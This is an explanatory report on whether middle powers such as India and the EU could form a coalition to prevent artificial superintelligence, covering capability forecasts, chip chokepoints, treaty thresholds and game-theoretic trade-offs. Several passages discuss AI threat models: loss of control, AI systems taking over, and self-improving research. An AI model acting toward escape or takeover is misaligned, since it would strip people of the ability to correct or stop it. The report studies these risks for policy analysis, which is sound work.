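# How middle powers might prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, and the arguments for and against

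## What is superintelligence, who is building it, and which states are middle powers?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies in the United States and China are trying to. People who fear the result have begun to ask whether middle powers could prevent it. Middle powers are states such as Japan, France, India and the Netherlands, which have significant economic, diplomatic or technological strength but cannot match the two superpowers, the United States and China, in the most advanced AI. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, 2025) sets out the fullest plan, an agreement among middle powers that could start without either superpower. It describes two dangers: loss of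 control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system, and a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could resist its holder.

### Superintelligence and today's AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, distinguish ASI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform at human level across all cognitive domains. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours halting development. They expect AGI to come first, but ASI might follow soon after. An AGI could do the work of AI researchers, and once AI systems do most of the work of building better ones (automated AI research), each generation could speed up the next. Scher and colleagues think this might produce substantially superhuman AI within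 months or a few years, so they would stop development before AGI.

Today's leading AI systems are language models that can also write and run programs, search for information and complete long tasks with little help. Much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, and the models remain weaker where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the testing organisation METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

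A system with even one lasting weakness of that sort would not be superintelligent, because the definition includes the word "all". But a system well short of superintelligence could still automate AI research, so forecasters tend to watch for that milestone first.

### Who leads in December 2026

Three American companies make the strongest publicly available models: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google, through Google DeepMind (Gemini 4). "Frontier AI" means the most capable systems at a given time. The order among the leaders changes quickly. Some observers had stopped counting Google as a frontier developer only months before its newest Gemini models did well on public tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly review of the field, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model on 3 December, but was still doing most of his work with an Anthropic model.

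Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, are close behind. Many publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, they thought the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

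The United States leads China by more in private investment and computing power than in the number of notable AI models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. In the same year, the United States produced 59 notable models, China 35 and South Korea eight. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, about 75% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters was in the United States as of May 2025 and 15% was in China, which left roughly a tenth for all other countries.

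### How close superintelligence may be

METR, a non-profit, maintains the best-known measure of AI capability. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. On METR's original chart, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

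ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more certain than any one point on it. This check did not test whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

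Forecast timelines shortened abruptly in November 2026, largely because of one investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

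Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based new forecasts on it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Their first milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. All of them now expect this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to ASI as defined above, will arrive before 2028. On its most aggressive settings, their earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they infer from METR's report. That is a reason to revise the model, as they did, but also some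 reason to doubt the estimate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what follows from them. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. Its evidence does not address the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that outperforms experts in every field, which may depend on collecting data outside AI research. He also questions the cause of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those extra chips would explain part of the faster progress.

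His third argument is about staff polls at Anthropic, in which people reported that AI made their work up to twelve times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up about 40% of headcount to keep current models rather than go back to a much older one. On his assumptions, that implies a gain of about 1.3 times. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues more generally that people may hand over every task they can specify and still be a bottleneck, because essential work between the tasks is hard to formalise.

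These objections weaken the case for ASI by 2027, but they are much weaker evidence that ASI is far off. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could potentially take over within six to twelve months. According to Segal, many leaders of the frontier companies think ASI is possible in three to five years, while other researchers doubt that current methods will produce it. The spread matters to governments because treaties usually take years to negotiate, and the shortest of these forecasts leave only months.

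### Why AI needs many chips, and who makes them

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. It depends on the number and quality of the chips and on how long they run. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, which are basic arithmetic operations such as addition and multiplication. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use.

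The total for a run is, to a good approximation:

training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Analysts often measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format widely used for training. If a developer achieves 40% of this in practice, one H100 would need about 80 years for a training run of 10^24 operations (FLOP), and 1,000 of them would need about a month. A run a hundred times larger would take 100,000 chips about a month. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 of them would cost about $31 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

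Several countries share the work of making such a chip. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, and other firms manufacture them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It projects the patterns for the finest layers onto the wafer with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells and that contain optics from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese firms supply many of the wafers, the light-sensitive coatings and much other equipment. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC or a specialist firm then joins processor and memory in one package, and data-centre operators connect thousands of these packages so they can work on a single training run.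 A step in this chain is a chokepoint if the few firms or states that control it can halt the whole chain. How much leverage it gives them depends largely on how soon a superpower could replace it.

### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have long used "middle power" for states that rank below the great powers and above the small ones, but they have never agreed on a list. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018) describes prosperous, technologically advanced countries with small or medium-sized populations, such as Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea, which would exclude India. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* includes India, along with Japan, Canada and much of Europe. Segal's list of "middle AI powers" includes the Gulf states and treats the European Union (EU) as one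 actor.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier work by the team behind the coalition plan, sorts states by what they can do. Middle powers have little chance of competing in a race to ASI, and mostly cannot pressure a superpower to stop on their own. For the question of prevention, this definition is more suitable than one based on wealth or population. It also classes Britain and France as middle powers, although they have permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council and count as great powers in other settings. Russia arguably qualifies too. Taiwan is an awkward case because most governments do not recognise it as a state and it could not easily sign a treaty.

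The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control the chokepoints in chip-making, but even they depend on the United States. For example, Noetra, a Japanese consortium building AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which American export rules could cover.

The EU and India have large markets. Brookings notes that access to European customers has already changed how big American technology companies behave. Europe's own AI programme is comparatively small. Public and private money for its planned "gigafactories" (large AI computing centres) comes to about €30 billion, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

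Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons. The Gulf states have energy and capital. The United Arab Emirates has used both to secure a place in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes the country as dependent on American technology but a valued partner. Canada has plentiful hydroelectric power, uranium and large pension funds.

Many other states have no such asset. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, 2026) distinguishes countries deeply integrated into the AI supply chain from those that are mainly exposed to AI's effects. Both kinds were affected in June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most capable models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted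 the order.

### The instruments

Middle powers that wanted to prevent ASI would have six main instruments:

- a coalition agreement, under which members act together and share the cost of any retaliation;
- compute limits, which cap the size of training runs and need verification, meaning ways for the parties to check on one another;
- export controls on chips and on the machines and materials for making them;
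- sanctions and restrictions on market access, which Amadori and colleagues would tie to red lines, defined AI activities that trigger an agreed response;
- sabotage or military force, which they would allow as self-defence in extreme cases;
- treaties that might influence a great power even if it refuses to sign.

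## Why would a middle power want to prevent superintelligence instead of sharing in it?

A middle power that used any of these instruments against a superpower would lose trade, and probably goodwill too. It could instead side with the superpower that seems more likely to build ASI and hope for a share of the benefits. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the main case against that choice by examining what would happen if no international agreement stopped the development of dangerous AI.

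### How the race would end

An AI company's progress now depends on its researchers, chips, money and much else. The paper supposes that AI systems take over the main research tasks. How fast a company's best AI improved would then depend largely on how good it already was, so the leading company would keep extending its lead. The same systems could also develop weapons and run cyberattacks, and at some point the lead would become a decisive strategic advantage.

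Superpowers that foresaw this would race, and the paper expects the race to end in one of three ways. One superpower could win and permanently dominate everyone else. A superpower could lose control of its AI, which the paper thinks would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Or the trailing superpower could realise it is about to lose and attack while it still can. An attack is more likely if AI progress is easy to predict, or if the leader fails to hide how far it has got.

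A middle power acting alone cannot keep up in this race or reliably stop it. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the paper predicts that superpowers would build their own supply chains in a handful of years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to define which AI activity would trigger a strike. It would also have no smaller step to take before a nuclear strike, so the threat would not be very believable.

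Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about American policy. The usual argument for racing assumes that ASI would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race also makes war, loss of control and the erosion of democracy more likely. They call the situation a trust dilemma because each side would rather stop if it could be sure that the other had stopped too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the race and found that incentives will favour speed until states have ways to coordinate that are based on a shared understanding of the risks.

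Some experts are less gloomy, including Sarah Kreps, who argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between the superpowers more stable.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the name "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins. According to Chatham House, a fully aligned state could get guaranteed access to AI, preferential treatment, security and lower costs, without paying to build up its own niche in the supply chain. These benefits come early, but the strategy succeeds in the end only if the superpowers avoid a major war and the patron builds ASI first, keeps control of it, and then respects its ally's sovereignty even though nobody could force it to.

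Here is an example with invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Illustrative chance | Chance that the wager pays off if this figure rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers avoid a major war | 80% | 19% |
| The patron builds ASI first | 60% | 25% |
| The patron keeps control of it | 70% | 22% |
| The patron respects its ally's sovereignty | 50% | 30% |

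The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 17%. The result is most sensitive to the patron's later conduct only because that has the lowest probability in this example, and when probabilities are multiplied, raising the lowest one to a given level increases the result most. Someone who thought the patron had only a 10% chance of keeping control would put the wager's chance of success at about 2%, and would care most about making AI safer.

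A government also has to consider what it would get by refusing the wager. Suppose that successful prevention is worth 80% as much as winning the wager, because the benefits of ASI come later or not at all. Suppose also that if prevention failed, an offended patron would be only 60% as likely to respect the country's sovereignty. The 17% chance of a good outcome from the wager would then fall to 10%. If every other outcome counts as zero, attempting prevention is the better choice when it has more than about a 10% chance of success. If the patron were 90% likely to behave well towards a loyal ally, prevention would need about a 20% chance of success. A country that would accept partial loss of autonomy, or a benign victory by the other superpower, should rate the wager higher than this.

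A state with ASI might treat its allies worse than the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use that monopoly to rule its allies, but it needed them for trade and bases, and a state with ASI might need nobody. In *The Three Filters*, a later and more personal essay, Amadori, the coalition plan's lead author, expects a government to take over any ASI project before it is finished, probably as a military one. He thinks even a robust democracy would treat the situation as a national emergency and leave the decisions to the part of the state with the weakest democratic oversight. The American order of June 2026, which cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, is mild by comparison, but it came while the United States still had plenty of reasons to keep its allies happy. A middle power might bargain for firmer guarantees before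 ASI arrives.

### Does automated research make a lead grow?

The most striking evidence for automation comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, by the company's own measure, its AI system Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the figure for February at under 1% and explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. None of the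 work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The 26% is Claude's rating of itself. It also describes who leads the work, and the remaining bottlenecks may still limit how fast that work produces better AI.

In a November interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement here means that AI helps to design, train and debug its successors. An interview remark is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. If progress gets harder as models improve, AI might do much of the work and still only keep the pace steady.

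METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled should count for more than either company's account, because METR is independent and measured the rate of progress itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the estimate with Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic would cross it if capabilities advanced at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation rather than extra computing power plausibly explained the change. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold very soon. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has.

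A doubling in speed is still some way from a runaway process, which needs each improvement to bring about the next. Suppose that one unit of improvement in AI helps researchers find a further *f* units, which in turn help them find *f*² more, and so on. The total is

1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …

The sum approaches 1/(1 − *f*) if *f* is less than 1, and grows without limit if *f* is 1 or more. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the real feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified picture, *f* would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback would add only 11–25% to each improvement. Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment. A doubled pace is hard to reconcile with feedback that weak, but it does not show that *f* has reached 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,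 emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although much of the evidence is redacted.

Results from direct tests of research ability are less impressive. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave frontier models a task resembling real research, which was to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result based on a single technique. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public records for algorithmic optimisation, the search for faster ways to do a computation, and found no appreciable acceleration by August. It describes this as puzzling, since AI had been doing well on individual problems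 of this kind. Reports from staff can also mislead. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a reported fourfold gain and guessed, with low confidence, that AI had in effect made the company's staff work about 1.55 times as fast.

Some leaders of the AI companies are unsure as well. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark, that says the leading companies may be close to automating AI research and that the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict.

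Strong feedback alone would not make the leader's advantage grow, because its rivals are automating their research too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's newest model had brought the company closer to the frontier than at any time since February. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, scored about the same as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. So far, followers are keeping up. But the gap in capability can grow even if the delay stays constant. If everyone's progress doubles in speed, a follower that stays six months behind is behind by what used to be a year's worth of progress.

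Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as a way to withhold information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes rivals could copy some of what it does. Amadori expects governments to steal from each other's ASI projects. If he is right, theft would work against the ever-growing lead that his own model predicts.

Even if the United States and China kept copying each other, so that neither could defeat the other, they might still leave everyone else behind, including middle powers. Segal thinks middle powers would never catch up if advanced models kept requiring enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital to build, and could also rapidly improve themselves.

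### Would a large lead be decisive?

A country with far better AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. To be safe from retaliation, it would have to find nearly all their missile submarines, disable their weapons or communications, or build a defence that stopped almost every warhead. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* suggests that superhuman cyberattacks might neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Nobody knows whether they could. The attacker could not rehearse on the real target, and it might lose several cities if the attempt failed.

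AI may make submarines easier to find. Navies expect a missile submarine to serve for about 40 years. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, a decade would bring a century's worth of progress, and submarines would have to hide from sensors their designers never considered. But someone would still have to build those sensors and put them in the sea, which would give the other side time to respond or to attack. These physical bottlenecks therefore make sudden dominance less likely, but they don't reduce the risk of war.

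Amadori doubts that several ASI powers could coexist in a stable balance. The balance would hold only if AI's usefulness in war reached physical limits before one power gained a decisive lead, which he thinks is unlikely. His argument seems to assume that a stable balance requires roughly equal strength, but nuclear deterrence has never required that. North Korea is far weaker than the United States and still deters an invasion, because it could do more damage than the United States would accept. To overcome this kind of deterrence, a power would have to use ASI to completely eliminate its rivals' ability to do such damage, which is much harder than getting ahead of them.

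This should only partly reassure a middle power, for two reasons. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons, and a lead too small to defeat China might be enough to coerce Belgium. A trailing superpower might also attack because it believed that its rival's lead would be decisive. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed ASI. They could act on that fear whether or not ASI would really work as a weapon.

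### What if progress levels off?

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) includes a plateau in capabilities among its possible futures. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* also treats a stall as one of three possible outcomes, although the company expects AI to become much more capable. If progress stalled well short of ASI, the main reason for prevention would disappear. Countries behind the leaders could catch up, siding with a superpower would be an ordinary alliance, and a coalition that had imposed sanctions would have suffered heavy losses to stop something that was not going to happen.

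If AI plateaued before reaching superintelligence, middle powers would still have problems. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* does not forecast this case in detail, but it warns that weaker AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power by putting huge numbers of people out of work, and flood democracies with targeted propaganda. American and Chinese companies might also automate much of a middle power's economy, which would reduce its diplomatic leverage. A ban on ASI would do little about any of this. Ideally, middle powers would know whether a plateau was coming before committing to prevention, but if they waited to find out, a superpower might come to believe ASI was within reach and would then be much harder to dissuade.

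### What would be lost by waiting?

About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that ASI might help to cure. Delaying ASI would also postpone any reduction in poverty or increase in economic growth it could bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing ASI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without ASI. His analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist.

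In his simplest calculation, the average person has about 40 years left to live. Suppose that ASI ended ageing and most disease, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy young adult. Life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the probability that ASI kills everyone is *p*, building it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

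In Bostrom's fuller models, safety can improve over time, and distant years and the later parts of very long lives count for less. Under many assumptions, he finds that the best policy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, rather than switch on ASI at the first opportunity. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so on Bostrom's terms a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than about 0.75% of its current value. If the risk *p* is 20%, it has to fall by about 0.6 percentage points a year. That is easy if researchers can use the time to make AI safer, but impossible if they can't learn much until more powerful systems exist.

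One reply is that ASI might extend life by much less. If it only doubled the 40 years that people have left, the acceptable risk in the simple calculation would fall from 97% to 50%. A middle power has a further reason for caution, because its people might not share in the gains. If they had a 40% chance of benefiting and otherwise lived out their normal lives, the acceptable risk would fall further, to about 29%. But with the 1,400-year figure it would still be 93%, so someone who expects ASI to abolish ageing should accept large risks even if access is doubtful.

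The answer is very different if future people count as much as present ones. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient chooses an operation, but a few companies in two countries would be choosing for everybody, including citizens of middle powers, who cannot vote for the governments that regulate those companies.

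Bostrom's argument is also much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one. Amadori wants states to coordinate first, and then to let anyone who still wishes to build ASI do so under very close supervision by all parties. No one knows whether the wait would last five years or a century, and the case for prevention gets weaker the longer it lasts.

Some people think there is little danger to wait out. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *AI is easy to control* (2023), put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at around 1%. They argue that developers can inspect and adjust every number inside an AI system and test it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a human being. Today's systems give this view some support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July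 models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Amadori replies that companies under competitive pressure make AI only as safe as it must be for customers to use it. They fix the failures that turn up often in ordinary work, and those fixes may not carry over to the new situation of AI systems taking charge of AI research. He also claims that all alignment work makes AI more capable, usually by more than it makes it safer. This looks too strong, and it would weaken his own case if true, because extra time for safety research would then help only if an agreement also kept companies from using the results to build more powerful systems.

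Even if alignment turned out to be easy, a middle power would still have to worry about war between the superpowers and what the winner would do next. In the example above, if the patron were certain to keep control of its ASI, the wager's chance of succeeding would rise only from 17% to 24%.

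## How could middle powers build a coalition without the United States or China?

Amadori and colleagues designed the coalition agreement because a middle power acting alone can do little against a superpower. They point to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues for the limits on AI and the checks that states are obeying them. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to take the lead. The coalition agreement adds a way for weaker states to push all other states, including superpowers, into such a system.

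### What the members would promise

As Amadori and colleagues summarise it, the agreement has four mechanisms: trade restrictions, escalating penalties, a right of pre-emptive self-defence, and escalation in unison.

The trade restrictions would cover every outsider, even those doing nothing dangerous. Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of their AI services. If the Netherlands joined, a Dutch firm could not sell chip-making machines to a country that had merely declined to join, and people in Amsterdam might lose access to American chatbots. Amadori and colleagues cite two arms-control treaties as precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to sell certain chemicals to states outside it, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires international inspection of nuclear exports to states without nuclear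 weapons. Great powers backed both treaties from early on, so they are better precedents for the trade rules than for starting a coalition without the United States or China.

The escalating penalties would depend on a state's conduct. If a state carried out dangerous AI research outside the verification system, members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally end all economic ties with it. Because members would set the red lines in advance, a government would know which penalties it faced before crossing one.

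In the most extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and would recognise one another's right to use force in self-defence before the research succeeded. Many states would dispute this reading of international law.

Members would take all these steps at the same time, partly to spread the cost of retaliation. If a superpower answered an embargo with tariffs that cost $60 billion, a country acting alone would bear all of it, while 30 countries acting together might lose $2 billion each. But the superpower could still direct all the tariffs at one member, so the others would need some way to compensate that member.

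### Which states would have to sign

These obligations would begin only once the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. A government could therefore sign early to show others that it was willing, without taking on the economic burden of sanctions too weak to work or antagonising a superpower while it was still nearly alone. Amadori and colleagues think 20% is enough to put real pressure on the superpowers, but low enough to reach without them. The population requirement presumably also keeps the agreement from being limited to rich countries.

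In 2025, world GDP was an estimated $117 trillion and world population about 8.2 billion, so a coalition would need about $23.4 trillion of GDP and 1.65 billion people. The United States and China together have about 43% of the GDP and 21% of the people, so the remaining countries have more than enough of both to meet these thresholds.

| Possible coalition | GDP | Population | Would it activate? |
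|---|---|---|---|
| Rich democracies: EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | $35.4 trillion (30%) | 0.76 billion (9%) | No |
| Rich democracies and India | $39.5 trillion (34%) | 2.22 billion (27%) | Yes |
| Rich democracies, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | $39.8 trillion (34%) | 1.76 billion (21%) | Yes |
| EU and India only | $25.2 trillion (22%) | 1.91 billion (23%) | Yes |
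| India and the rich democracies outside the EU | $18.4 trillion (16%) | 1.77 billion (22%) | No |

The rich democracies easily meet the GDP requirement but have less than half the population they need. Adding India alone would close the gap. Without India, they would have to win over at least four large developing countries, because adding Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, the most populous countries after India, China and the United States, would bring them to only 19% of the world's population.

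The EU is almost as hard to replace. Without it, India and the rich democracies outside the EU would fall well short on GDP. The EU and India could activate the agreement on their own, but only by a thin margin. If each EU member decided for itself and Germany, France or Italy stayed out, the two would fall short on GDP. Measuring GDP by purchasing power, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, would cut the rich democracies' share to about 23% but would not change the pattern.

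The plan's first task is therefore to persuade the EU and India, and both would know how much the plan depended on them. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also had a double threshold for taking effect, based on the number of countries that ratified it and their share of emissions. After the United States pulled out, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which secured the EU's backing for its entry into the World Trade Organization before ratifying in 2004. India could ask for much more, such as access to chips or guaranteed investment.

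A coalition could pass the thresholds without having much control over chips. India, Brazil, Indonesia and a few dozen other countries could in principle reach both without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, but their export controls would then do little to restrict a superpower. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, argues that an agreement can be effective without universal membership if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. Control of these is a more relevant test for the technical side of prevention, while GDP is a better guide to how much trade the members could withhold.

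Governments have begun to discuss coalitions of this general kind. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on democratic middle powers to work together against the breakdown of the world order. Emerson (2026) argues in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* that the EU and its members would have to play a major part. An article in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that middle powers have complementary strengths, including Europe's market, Canada's energy and Britain's financial sector, and could together rival the influence of the superpowers.

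Elbridge Colby, a senior official at the American defence department, disagrees. According to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, he wrote in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. He has an interest in the matter, but Carney's appeal does leave the basis vague. A government might welcome more trade with other middle powers and still refuse to embargo the United States over AI research. A coalition against ASI would need its members to agree that ASI itself is a danger.

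The United States and China are also recruiting countries to their own AI groups. Brookings counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led group for cooperation on AI and its supply chains, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Rich democracies are thus drawn towards the American group, while some of the populous states they would need for a coalition are in the Chinese one. Belonging to either group need not stop a government from signing the coalition agreement, but it gives that government something to lose. However, Vision of Humanity's *The Great Fragmentation* (2026) finds that many middle powers have become more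 influential while choosing not to align with either superpower, which might make them more open to a third group.

### Why an outsider might join

Every country would benefit if others prevented a catastrophe, so every government has a reason to leave the work to them. Economists know this problem well from climate policy, where a country that cuts its emissions bears the full cost while most of the benefit goes abroad. In the simplest model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), ten equal countries that each consider only their own share of the damage would set a carbon price at 10% of the level that is best for the world. With countries of realistic sizes, the figure is about 12%.

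Voluntary coalitions improve on this only slightly. As a coalition grows, it accounts for more of the world's climate damage and asks more of each member, so each member saves more by leaving. Nordhaus finds that among ten identical countries, the only stable arrangement is five pairs, which raises the average carbon price to a fifth of the ideal level. He calls this the small coalition paradox.

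His solution is a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and penalise outsiders by putting the same percentage tariff on all imports from them, not just carbon-intensive ones. He calculated that a fairly low tariff would bring in most countries, as long as the agreed carbon price was no more than about $50 a ton.

Suppose a hypothetical country exports $500 billion of goods a year and would have to spend $5 billion of that to follow the club's rules. The club charges outsiders a 3% tariff, which the country's exporters absorb. If club members buy a fifth of its exports, staying out costs $3 billion and the country stays out. If they buy two fifths, staying out costs $6 billion and it joins. Its joining makes the club a bigger market, so the tariff costs the remaining outsiders more, and a country with higher compliance costs may join next.

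Amadori and colleagues expect their coalition to grow by this kind of snowball effect, but it can also stall. In the example, the country joins only when the club buys more than a third of its exports. If the club starts with a fifth of every outsider's export market and no outsider will join at that level, it won't grow. The 20% thresholds determine when the penalties begin, but the coalition might need to be considerably larger before the penalties persuade anyone to join.

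One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at relatively low cost to themselves. The coalition against ASI would struggle to meet this condition. A tariff at least brings in revenue, but an export ban means the exporter loses sales, and a restriction on foreign AI services could leave a member's companies with worse tools than their competitors.

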